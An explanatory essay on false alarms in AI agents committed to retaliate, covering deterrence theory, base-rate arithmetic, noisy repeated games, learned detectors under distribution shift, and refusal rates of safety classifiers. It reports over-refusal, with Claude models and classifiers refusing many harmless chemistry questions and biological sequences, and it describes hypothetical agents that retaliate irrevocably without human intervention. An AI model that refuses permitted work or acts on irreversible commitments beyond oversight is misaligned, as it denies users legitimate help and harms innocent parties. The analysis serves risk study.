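# False alarms in AI agents committed to retaliate

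## Committed retaliation and the detector it depends on

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening to punish it. States use it against attack, unions use it against wage cuts, and an operator could program a software agent to strike back at anyone who breaks into its network. Some of these threats rest on a commitment, an arrangement that makes an agent carry out a stated response even when doing so no longer serves it. The provocation is the act that the commitment is meant to deter by punishing it, and the trigger is the condition, fixed in advance, that sets off the response. A committed agent retaliates once it judges that the trigger condition holds, without reconsidering whether to retaliate.

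Ideally, the trigger condition holds if and only if a provocation has occurred. In practice, a detector has to judge each case. The detector may be a hand-written rule, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language model that checks messages for threats. A false positive, or false alarm, occurs when the detector reports a provocation that didn't happen, which leads the committed agent to punish someone who did nothing.

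### Why an agent would bind itself

*Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the classic account of why anyone would accept such an arrangement. Some threats need no commitment. A firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does would want to do so anyway. But a driver who threatens to ram any car that does not yield would damage both cars, and would gain nothing by ramming once the other driver had failed to yield. The other driver can work this out too, so the threat deters only if the first driver has arranged beforehand that he must follow through. Schelling lists several ways to do this, including staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further costs.

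An AI system could fill that last role. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, note that autonomous agents might serve as commitment devices, since they can carry out actions that depend on complicated conditions. These conditions create the need for a detector. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) separates unconditional commitments, which bind an agent to an action whatever happens, from conditional ones, which depend on what others do. Conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct, but they can support precise threats and promises. A pledge to retaliate is conditional, so unlike a pledge to attack regardless, it relies on a correct judgement of what others have done.

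Schelling's advice for making a threat believable is to leave "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying it out. Once the provocation has happened, deterrence has failed and both sides would rather avoid the punishment. Any vagueness in the terms gives the threatener a way out, and the other side can see it. A strong commitment therefore has to hold when both sides want to undo it, which is also when a mistake would be discovered. An agent that stops to ask whether punishment is still worthwhile will probably recheck the evidence, and a commitment that keeps it from stopping also prevents that check.

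An agent that checked only whether the provocation really happened, without weighing the costs of retaliating, would in principle still punish every real provocation. But Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, observes that adversaries may suspect a threatener of making false claims about the conditions to justify a more convenient response. A factual review that the threatener controls can therefore guard against false alarms but also give it an excuse to depart from its commitment. Myerson would have independent observers judge whether a response fits the conditions, which addresses that suspicion but takes time that an automated exchange may not allow.

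Schelling remarks that no threat is too large as far as the power to deter goes, because a threat large enough to succeed never has to be carried out. This reasoning holds only if false alarms never trigger retaliation. An agent with an imperfect detector will sometimes retaliate even when deterrence has worked completely, and the size of the punishment then matters a great deal.

### Detector, threshold and response

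A retaliation policy has three parts: a detector that scores how much each event resembles a provocation, a threshold score above which the agent treats the event as a provocation, and the response that follows. Committing to retaliate makes the response harder to withhold but does not change the detector's accuracy.

Two rates describe how well the detector performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, T, is the share of real provocations that it flags. The false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless events that it flags. A real provocation that it misses is a false negative. Schelling illustrates both errors with a military warning system, which may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and trigger an attack on the supposed enemy. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but on a given budget, reducing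 one generally increases the other.

The same trade-off appears in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, studied software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. A detector that flags everything has T and F both equal to 1, and one that flags nothing has both equal to 0. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve joins these extremes and gives the T available at each F. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, computes such curves for a coalition of four members who must decide together whether to retaliate. The coalition's voting rule serves as the threshold, and choosing a rule means trading credible deterrence against the risk of escalation.

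In Schelling's model, a side that thinks an attack has become more likely tends to demand less evidence before it "retaliates", which raises its rate of false alarms. Its opponent is then more likely to be attacked by mistake, and so has reason to demand less evidence too. The risk can grow even if both sides are rational, though Schelling allows that in some circumstances a side would demand more evidence instead.

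False positives also differ in what the detector gets wrong. An event error is a false positive about what happened, and the seagull case involves only this kind of error. An intent error is a false positive about why it happened, such as reading an accident or a conflicting order as hostility. Better sensors can correct event errors but may not help with intent errors.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) sorts real examples from cyber conflict into false alarms, failures to detect an attack, and misidentification of the attacker. In 1998 the United States Department of Defense traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi, attributed them to Iraq, and sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The attack was real, but the judgement about Iraq was an event error, since Iraq had done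 nothing. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported to the FBI what looked like a Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired hackers to simulate a Russian incursion. Baliga and colleagues class this as a false alarm. It is close to a pure intent error, because someone did probe the system, and the observers were wrong about who was behind the probe and why.

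Commitment tends to produce errors of this second kind. Schelling says that a threat must be tied to overt acts rather than intentions, because only visible acts give the threatened party and onlookers something definite to check. The threat may even have to cover carrying weapons rather than using them, or being near a crime rather than committing it. A trigger defined this way is precise, but it will respond to the hired tester as readily as to the spy.

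### How rare provocations swamp an accurate detector

T and F describe how the detector treats events whose nature is already known. Someone on the receiving end of a retaliation cares about the reverse question, which is how likely it is that a flagged event was a real provocation. That quantity is the precision, and it depends on a third number, the base rate b, which is the share of all observed events that are real provocations. Bayes' theorem gives

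precision = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F)

The numerator is the share of all events that are provocations and set off the detector. The second term of the denominator is the share of all events that are harmless but set it off.

Suppose one event in 10,000 is a provocation (b = 0.0001), and the detector catches 99% of provocations (T = 0.99) and flags one in a thousand harmless events (F = 0.001). A million events then divide as follows.

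| | Provocations | Harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | about 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 998,900 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

The agent retaliates about 1,099 times and is right 99 times, a precision of 9%. The other retaliations hit someone innocent, even though most people would call the detector excellent.

Better detection of real provocations hardly helps. Raising T to a perfect 1 adds one correct retaliation and leaves the thousand false alarms in place. F has to fall to about one in 10,000, roughly the base rate itself, for precision to reach one half, and to about one in 90,000 for it to reach 90%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for intrusion detection. His hypothetical installation produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, only about two thirds of alarms would be genuine at a false-positive rate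 of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in 1,000. He assumed the inputs, but the arithmetic holds wherever harmless events vastly outnumber hostile ones.

Axelsson expected a security officer faced with so many false alarms to learn to ignore them. Ignoring alarms is itself a failure, but it limits the damage from false ones. A committed agent does not learn to ignore them, so it keeps responding to each false alarm in the same way.

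A threat can still deter well, at least for a single event. Myerson treats the deterrent value of a threat as proportional to the probability of punishing an adversary who provokes minus the probability of punishing one who does not. For an agent that punishes whatever its detector flags, that difference is T − F, or 0.989 in the example, close to the maximum of 1. The difference does not depend on the base rate, so the threatener can see that its threat deters well and still miss that most of its punishments are mistakes.

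False alarms weaken deterrence more when there are many events. Suppose a neighbour does a thousand harmless things in a year, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off the detector. The neighbour has a 63% chance of suffering at least one retaliation without having provoked anyone. Adding a single real provocation raises the chance to nearly 100%. Good behaviour over the year therefore lowers the chance of retaliation by about 36 percentage points, compared with almost 99 for a single event. This is one way to see why Baliga and colleagues, with a more elaborate model, find that fewer false alarms make deterrence stronger.

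The detector's precision gets worse if the threat works. If provocations become ten times rarer, b falls to one in 100,000. The detector still raises about a thousand false alarms per million events, but only about ten of its flags are correct. Precision drops to 1%, so almost every remaining punishment is an error.

In the model of Baliga and colleagues, a defender gains something by retaliating against the right attacker and suffers an extra loss for hitting the wrong one. At 9% precision, an uncommitted defender would retaliate only if the gain were at least about ten times the loss. A committed defender retaliates whatever the ratio. Baliga and colleagues still find that the ability to commit improves deterrence, provided the defender chooses the policy well. The best policy may prescribe a milder response than an uncommitted defender would choose when it is especially unclear who was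 responsible. An agent can fix such a graded policy in advance, so it need not restore the discretion that Schelling wanted to remove. The policy does, however, require accurate estimates of the detector's uncertainty.

All of these figures assume that F is the same in use as in testing, but it can rise in use. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a detector was built or trained for and those it is used in. Another is ambiguous wording, since, as Myerson notes of strategic conditions generally, no finite number of words describes the precise boundaries of what a threatener is asking for. A third is ontological mismatch, where the categories used to state the commitment do not fit the situation at all, as when a rule about "attacks by a foreign state" is applied to a program that no state controls.

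### The worry about AI commitments

Schelling had already identified the basic danger for governments, writing that it is unreasonable to deny the possibility of "an irrevocable action taken on a false alarm". Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends the analysis of commitment to artificial general intelligences, hypothetical AI systems with broadly human-level or greater abilities. Clifton argues that such systems might still fall into damaging conflict even if they could make more credible promises than people can, because they would sometimes have to commit themselves without knowing what others had committed to, and could end up bound to incompatible demands. More credible commitments could also embolden agents to make threats more often, with greater losses overall when they carry them out. He recommends studying how early systems reason about commitments, so that they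 do not lock in catastrophic ones.

Clifton's argument concerns agents that maximise expected utility, and he does not list a faulty detector among the causes of conflict. His agents come into conflict because they could not foresee each other's commitments. False alarms are a separate danger, which remains even when only one agent has made a commitment and everyone else is peaceful.

Hammond and colleagues warn that using AI agents to make deterrent threats effectively removes the human from the loop, which could be disastrous if, for example, a nuclear submarine's warning system gave a false positive. They also note that such a threat may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene, which gives whoever wants the strongest deterrent a reason to remove the person who might notice the mistake. They add that commitments triggered by a few agents could cascade through a network.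 *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which states encode their defence policies directly into drones and each automated counterattack crosses another boundary and sets off the next. The scenario is hypothetical and provides no evidence about how likely such a chain would be.

The warning from Hammond and colleagues is better supported, though little of the support bears directly on AI agents. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, and an automated American missile-defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003. From these they infer, by a reasonable analogy, that "similarly inflexible commitments" by AI systems could lead to uncontrolled escalation unless designers build in fail-safes and oversight. They wrote in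 2025 that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread, and called for preliminary studies of the risks.

No documented AI system combines an irrevocable commitment, a learned detector and the power to retaliate seriously. Military systems have had the weapons, and in the Soviet case something close to an irrevocable commitment, but they relied on older kinds of detector or left people able to intervene. Agents trained to play games can learn to recognise and punish a defector, but only points are at stake. In language models, the detector is learned and the trigger may be an ordinary sentence, but usually nothing commits the model to acting on its first reading.

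## What false alarms do to retaliatory strategies in repeated games

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly can retaliate against retaliation, so one false alarm may affect all their later dealings. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. Defecting saves c whatever the other player does, so if there is only one round, both defect and get nothing, although each would have gained b − c if both had cooperated. If the game continues, each player's threat to stop cooperating if the other defects can keep both cooperating.

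In a repeated game, the provocation is defection, and each player must detect it. Suppose each player independently misreads the other's cooperation as defection with probability e = 0.01 per round, and never misreads defection as cooperation. In the terms used earlier, F = 0.01 and T = 1.

### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

A player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until she sees a defection and then defects forever. If both players use it and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round is 1 − 0.99², or 0.0199. The first false alarm therefore comes after about 50 rounds on average (1/0.0199). Only about 2% of pairs would still be cooperating after 200 rounds.

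The player who misread the move defects from the next round on. The other player, who had cooperated, sees a real defection and defects forever too. After that, both detectors are correct in every round, and neither player observes anything that would reveal that the conflict began with an error.

Tit-for-tat looks much milder, because it answers one defection with one defection. A player using it cooperates at first and then copies the move she saw the other player make in the previous round. Suppose both players use it, and A misreads a cooperative move by B as a defection. In the next round, A defects while B cooperates. In the round after that, B defects in reply, while A cooperates because she has just seen B cooperate. They keep taking turns punishing each other for the previous punishment.

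This alternation lasts until another misreading. Only one player cooperates in each round, so there is only one move to misread, and the wait averages 1/0.01, or 100, rounds. Then both players defect at once. Since neither ever mistakes a defection for cooperation, neither has a reason to start cooperating again. Mutual defection is therefore permanent after about 50 + 100 = 150 rounds on average. (Occasionally both players misread in the same round and skip the alternation, but this hardly changes the figure.)

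A better detector only delays permanent mutual defection. With e = 0.001, it starts after an average of about 500 rounds for grim trigger and 1,500 for tit-for-tat. Two programs exchanging one message a second would play 1,500 rounds in 25 minutes.

### Forgiveness as a repair

Generous tit-for-tat adds one rule: a player who perceives a defection ignores it with probability g and cooperates anyway. Let x be the share of rounds in which a player cooperates in the long run, which is the same for both players. After a cooperative move, the other player cooperates unless she misreads it and does not forgive it, so she cooperates with probability 1 − e(1 − g). After a defection she cooperates with probability g. In the long run, then,

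x = x[1 − e(1 − g)] + (1 − x)g

which gives

x = g / (g + e(1 − g))

With a false alarm rate of e = 0.01, players who forgive one perceived defection in three (g = 1/3) cooperate about 98% of the time. Forgiving one in ten gives 92%, and even forgiving one in a hundred gives 50%. Ordinary tit-for-tat never forgives (g = 0), so for any positive e the formula gives zero cooperation, meaning that the players end up defecting permanently.

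A committed agent retaliates whenever its detector reports a provocation, so its g is zero, and it cannot correct the first mistake or stop the retaliation that follows. Once the players are alternating defections or defecting together, the defections they see are real, so even an agent with a perfect detector would keep punishing. The exchange ends only if one player sees a defection and does not retaliate, which an irrevocable commitment to retaliate rules out.

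An operator could write forgiveness into the commitment, much as the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model commits in advance to a milder response for doubtful cases. For example, the agent might have a random one-in-three chance of not retaliating after each alarm. But others could not tell a forgiven alarm from an empty threat, which again raises Schelling's worry about discretion.

### Price wars that nobody provoked

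Another way to limit the damage is to end the punishment after a fixed time. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses a cartel that does this. Its firms hold back output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not the others' output, and the price falls both when a firm overproduces and when demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. When the market price drops below it, they all raise output to the level they would choose as ordinary competitors. They keep it there for a set number of periods, which an outsider would call a price war, and then resume colluding.

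In the model's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Each firm can work out what the others will find profitable, so it knows that they are keeping to the agreement and that a low price reflects only weak demand. Every price war is therefore a false alarm, and the firms know this when they start it.

The firms fight price wars even though they are confident that nobody has cheated, because their agreement depends on it. If they overlooked low prices whenever they were confident, they would overlook every low price, since they are always confident. Any firm could then overproduce without risk, and the others would no longer have grounds for their confidence. In equilibrium, the expected loss from making a price war slightly more likely exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more. Without price wars, there would be no such loss to deter firms from overproducing.

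Unlike Schelling's driver, the firms do not need to bind themselves to retaliate. Once a price war starts, competitive output is each firm's most profitable choice as long as the others also produce competitively.

The length of the punishment matters a great deal. Let D be the extra profit per period from colluding rather than fighting, F the probability that weak demand alone sets off a price war in a collusive period, and β the value today of one unit of profit next period. If the firms resume colluding N periods after the low price, the cartel is worth

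D / (1 − β + F(β − β^N))

to each firm, on top of what it would earn under permanent competition. In a numerical example by Green and Porter, firms observe prices weekly, F is 0.025, and a price war lasts ten weeks (N = 11). The firms collude for 40 weeks on average before the next war, so they fight about once a year and spend a fifth of their time fighting. If β is 0.999, false alarms cost the cartel about 20% of the value it would have with a perfect signal. Permanent price wars at the same trigger price would cost it more than 96%. That comparison overstates the gap somewhat, since a permanent punishment deters more strongly and would let the firms choose a lower trigger price with fewer false alarms.

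The example's figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, and Green and Porter take his study as presumptive evidence that the cartel worked this way. They admit that their assumptions are restrictive. All the firms see the same price, so they start and end each price war together. In the tit-for-tat example, only one player sees the supposed defection, and the other does not know why she is being punished. The firms must also know how often weak demand will start a price war. Porter found that the most profitable cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal periods to make its price wars rarer and shorter.

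### How people play when moves go wrong

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people respond to such errors. They had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other on computers at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, so games averaged eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Subjects learned when their own move had been reversed, but saw only the other player's final move. Since they saw that move accurately, punishing a player whose cooperation had been reversed was an intent error rather than an event error.

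Fudenberg and colleagues set the ratio of b to c at 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At 1.5, where always defecting is the only equilibrium, subjects cooperated in 32% of moves. At the higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. For the ratio of 4, the researchers also ran sessions with fewer errors and sessions with none.

| With b = 4c | No errors | Errors in 1 of 16 moves | Errors in 1 of 8 moves |
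|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Cooperation right after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Return to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share using grim trigger | 15% | 3% | 4% |
| Estimated share using tit-for-tat | 14% | 4% | 7% |

Subjects were slower to punish when errors were possible, and many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a first defection to error. This was enough to keep cooperation as high as it was without errors when the error rate was lower, but not when it was higher.

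Patient players also earned more when cooperation was valuable. Fudenberg and colleagues used simulations to estimate what each strategy would earn against the mix that subjects actually played. With b = 4c and errors in one of eight moves, a player who punished only after two defections in a row would earn 29.7 points, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting. With b = 1.5c, always defecting would earn the most of these at 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 for grim trigger and 1.5 for the patient strategy. Patient players can also be exploited. At b = 4c, a player who defected in the first round and was patient afterwards would have earned slightly more than the best strategy in use, although no subject seems to have tried this.

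One strategy they studied punishes permanently, like grim trigger, but only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. With b = 4c, this is an equilibrium for error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not when there are no errors. A committed agent could likewise wait for two alarms in a row. In the misperception example above, its first permanent punishment would then come after about 5,000 rounds instead of 50, assuming errors are independent. But a learned detector that misreads one kind of message will probably misread the next message of the same kind, in which case a second alarm adds little evidence.

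FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, in 2016, and records it as successful. The experiment shows what people do when they know the error rate and can reconsider after every round. Committed agents cannot reconsider, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about them.

In larger groups, false alarms can reach people who had no part in the original dispute. Some theories of cooperation among strangers rely on contagious punishment, in which anyone who meets a defector then defects against her own next partner. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, prove that this breaks down if even a small fraction of players are committed to a fixed behaviour, retaliatory or not, regardless of what it earns them. Cooperation can still survive in games where defecting gains more against a defector than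 against a cooperator, provided players can look up at least two of a partner's past moves. Players must then cooperate with anyone who has a clean record, defect some of the time against anyone with one recorded defection, and always defect against anyone with two or more.

Heller and Mohlin also consider observers who can see that a past meeting ended in conflict but not who caused it, so they can't tell the victim from the defector. In some games, deterrence requires future partners to punish a record of conflict at least half the time. Each conflict marks two people, so punishment at that rate turns each conflict into at least one new one on average, and defection spreads until nearly everyone defects.

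### When a faulty detector still deters

Whether a threat deters at all depends on what a rival can gain by ignoring it. Suppose a rival gains G by provoking a committed agent and loses L if the agent retaliates. If he provokes, the agent retaliates with probability T, and his expected payoff is G − TL. If he holds back, a false alarm still brings retaliation with probability F, and his expected payoff is −FL. A rival who cares only about expected payoffs holds back if −FL ≥ G − TL, or

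(T − F)L ≥ G

With L = 10 and G = 4, the detector needs a T at least 0.4 above its F. The table compares two detectors.

| | T | F | Payoff from provoking | Payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive detector | 0.90 | 0.20 | −5.0 | −2.0 |
| More sensitive detector | 0.95 | 0.60 | −5.5 | −6.0 |

Only the less sensitive detector deters the rival, even though the more sensitive one misses half as many provocations. The added sensitivity lowers a provoker's payoff by another half point and an innocent rival's by another four points. A rival who expects to be punished most of the time whether or not it provokes may as well take the gain from provoking. An operator who lowers the threshold to catch more provocations therefore strengthens deterrence only if T rises by more than F.

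The operator could instead make the punishment heavier. With the more sensitive detector, L would have to rise to about 11.4 to restore deterrence. A rival who never provoked anyone would then lose an expected 6.9 points, compared with 2 under the less sensitive detector.

The same condition limits how forgiving tit-for-tat can be. Defecting saves c, but a punished defector loses b in the next round. A generous player punishes a defection with probability 1 − g and a cooperative move with probability e(1 − g). If we ignore the chance that the game ends before she can punish, her threat deters defection when (1 − g)(1 − e)b ≥ c. With e = 0.01 and b = 2c, she can forgive up to about 49% of perceived defections. With b = 1.5c, the limit is just under one third, so the g of 1/3 used above would be slightly too high.

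### The dispute over wrongful conviction

Economists who study law apply this condition to courts that sometimes convict innocent people, and usually trace it to Ivan Png's 1986 article on judicial error. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates it with a $50 fine. If the court convicts half of all offenders, the expected fine for offending is $25, and only people who stand to gain more than that will offend. If the court also convicts a tenth of innocent people, they face an expected fine of $5. Offending then adds only $20 to the expected fine, so anyone who stands to gain more than $20 will offend. A one-point rise in the percentage of wrongful convictions weakens deterrence exactly as much as a one-point rise in the percentage of wrongful acquittals.

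Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this holds for only some mistakes. In a mistake of act, the court misjudges what the defendant did, for instance because a radar gun misreads a car's speed. In a mistake of identity, the court convicts the wrong person for a real crime. A person risks being convicted of someone else's bank robbery whether or not he robs a bank himself, so this risk adds the same expected punishment to both choices and does not affect the comparison between them.

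For a committed agent, the objection means that a single false-positive rate is not enough to predict deterrence, which depends on whether a rival can lower his risk of punishment by behaving well. If the detector classifies his routine network traffic as an attack, T − F shrinks and he has less reason to hold back. If it attributes somebody else's attacks to him, as the Pentagon blamed Iraq for the teenagers' intrusions in 1998, his risk may be the same whether he attacks or not. The punishment is just as undeserved, but it does not directly give him a reason to attack.

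Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that every mistake of identity also lets a guilty person go free. In their example, when people face a 10% risk of conviction for somebody else's crime, an offender's chance of correct conviction falls from 50% to 40%. The extra risk cancels out, as Lando says, but the expected fine for one's own crime falls from $25 to $20, which weakens deterrence.

Lando had considered this effect and thought it small. Suppose one crime in ten leads to a wrongful conviction, and investigators would otherwise have caught the real offender in 30% of those cases. An offender's chance of punishment then falls by only about three percentage points. The disagreement depends on how often a wrongful conviction replaces a correct one. If most of the crimes behind wrongful convictions would otherwise have gone unsolved, few offenders escape punishment because of the mistake. A committed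 agent that retaliates once and then considers the matter closed would be closer to Garoupa and Rizzolli's case, because punishing the wrong party would end its search for the right one.

*Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* gives another reason why mistakes of identity might weaken deterrence. When courts convict many innocent people, a criminal record is weaker evidence of guilt, so offenders have less stigma to fear. An agent that often retaliates by mistake could weaken deterrence in a similar way if onlookers stop treating its retaliation as a sign of guilt.

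The claim that both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally has also drawn criticism as it applies to mistakes of act. *The Effect of Type-1 Error on Deterrence* points out that people who obey the law are less likely to end up in court, so courts have fewer chances to convict them wrongly. This matters less for automated retaliation, because a program that scores every event in a network routinely examines harmless events, and F already counts all of them.

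Laboratory experiments suggest that punishing innocent people weakens deterrence, but their results differ on how much. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, let subjects decide whether to steal from one another under different error rates. Wrongful punishment and failure to punish thieves both led to more theft. Wrongful punishment had the stronger effect, as they had predicted for people who dislike risk or losses or who particularly dislike wrongful punishment. Markussen, Tyran and Putterman (2016), in *Judicial error and cooperation*, had subjects contribute to a common fund under an authority that sometimes punished full contributors and sometimes let free riders off. Both errors reduced cooperation by similar amounts.

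All these results concern a choice between obeying and offending. Many real choices are a matter of degree, and in those cases false alarms can make people too careful. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) describes models in which a driver who fears that a court will set the safe speed too low drives more slowly than she should, because each reduction in speed also reduces her risk of liability. She drives faster than she should only if the court's judgements vary so widely that slowing down gives her little protection. Rivals of a committed agent might likewise give up harmless activities that could set off its detector, such as testing the security of a shared network. They would lose the benefits of those activities even in years when the agent never retaliated, and its operator could easily mistake their caution for successful deterrence.

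## Why learned detectors fail when conditions change

A learned detector is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines the numbers that represent an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into a single score. During training, a program adjusts the weights until examples labelled as provocations score high and examples labelled as harmless score low. The operator then picks a threshold above which an event counts as a provocation. To get a false-positive rate of 0.1%, she can score 10,000 harmless examples and set the threshold so that only ten exceed it.

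The threshold gives F = 0.1% for events like those examples. Suppose their scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 cuts off the top 0.1%. Now suppose that harmless events score one standard deviation higher on average once the detector is in use, perhaps because the training data came from quieter months. The threshold is then 2.09 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.8% of harmless events exceed it. F has risen eighteenfold, although the detector hasn't changed and nobody has become more hostile. In the earlier example with one provocation per 10,000 events, precision would fall from 9% to about 0.5%.

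Such a shift raises F by a larger factor when the threshold is strict. The same shift turns an F of 5% into about 26%, a fivefold rise, but it turns an F of one in 100,000 into about one in 1,800, a rise of more than fifty times. An operator who accounts for base rates will set a very low F when provocations are rare, which leaves her most exposed to a shift. She could restore the old F by raising the threshold from 3.09 to 4.09, but only if she knew that the shift had happened. She would also miss more provocations, with T falling from 99% to about 91% if their scores have the same spread and have not moved.

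A low average F can hide a much higher F in one group of events. If 5% of harmless events come from a group that scores one standard deviation higher than the rest, F over all events is still below 0.2%, but that group accounts for about half of the false alarms.

### One threshold for different people

British police forces, for example, use software that compares a suspect's photograph with more than 19 million custody photos and returns possible matches. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software, and a press report in the AI Incident Database gives the false-positive rates at one of the lower settings as 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. At that setting, the rate was a hundred times higher for Asian subjects than for white subjects. If the match scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations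 between the two groups' average scores would be enough to produce this.

The Home Office says it has since bought an algorithm with no statistically significant bias. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

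F can also change when the people stay the same. Computer Weekly reports the laboratory's results for a system that scans passers-by for faces on a watchlist. At one setting, the system falsely matched one person in 60,000 with 1,000 faces on the watchlist, and one in 6,000 with 10,000. Each added face is another chance of an accidental match. If an agent compared every visitor with a growing list of known attackers, its F would rise in the same way.

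The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer that confronted, searched and banned customers because of false face recognition matches. One of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting higher false-positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

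### Shifts that go unnoticed

Researchers had documented the effects of distribution shift on image classifiers by 2019. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test made of corrupted versions of ordinary images. Common corruptions, as *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines them, change how an image looks but not what it depicts. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness to corruption between AlexNet and the later ResNet, although classifiers had improved greatly on clean images. Even a mild change in the images can reduce accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing classifiers on new images collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible, and the classifiers still did worse on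 them.

An operator may not notice when this happens. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until someone supplies correct labels, and periodic checks may take days or weeks to reveal the problem. For a committed agent, the people it has wrongly punished are a likely source of correct labels, but their protests will not help if the agent never reconsiders.

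A monitor can check for shifts without labels. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than a set amount. He tested it with four classifiers and five kinds of shift, and it detected 86.8% of the shifts. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 inputs on average. In the normal example above, 40 harmless inputs after the shift would produce 0.7 mistaken retaliations on average.

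A real shift could be harder to catch than most of the ones Leong tested. He made most of his by replacing harmless prompts with mostly harmful ones, which changes the scores more obviously than a gradual change in harmless traffic would. The monitor also has a threshold, and its own false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent on mixed production traffic when he didn't recalibrate it. His paper is a single-author preprint, so other researchers still need to confirm these figures.

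### Error rates of safety classifiers in use

Companies that offer language models run safety classifiers on conversations. These classifiers are a useful comparison for a committed agent's detector because whatever they flag triggers an automatic response, though usually only a refusal.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system that the AI company Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving out information about chemical weapons. They trained it on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the system's successor. *BioFirewall* (2026) measures the share of harmless biological sequences that three Claude models refused to assess.

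| Detector | Harmless inputs | Flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| First system, Sharma and colleagues | Ordinary user traffic | 0.38% (added refusals) |
| First system, Sharma and colleagues | Chemistry questions from the MMLU benchmark | 1.50% |
| First system, Sharma and colleagues | Harder chemistry questions from the GPQA benchmark | 26.05% |
| Successor, Anthropic | One month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% |
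| Claude Haiku 4.5, *BioFirewall* | Biological sequences | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, *BioFirewall* | Biological sequences | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, *BioFirewall* | Biological sequences | 37.6% |

The first system's false-alarm rate was 17 times higher on the harder chemistry questions than on the easier ones. Most users rarely ask about advanced chemistry, so the rate for ordinary traffic is a poor guide to what a working chemist would experience. Even the successor's false-alarm rate of 0.05% would be too high for an agent that retaliates against rare provocations. With one provocation per 10,000 events and T = 0.99, its precision would be about 17%.

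The Claude models in the *BioFirewall* test also illustrate the earlier point about T − F. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 76.4%. If an agent treated each refusal as an alarm, Sonnet would catch slightly more toxins, but its T − F would be only 0.45, compared with 0.70 for Opus. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal does not prove that the model screened the sequence. For example, Haiku 4.5 rejected one harmless sequence because it contained invalid letters.

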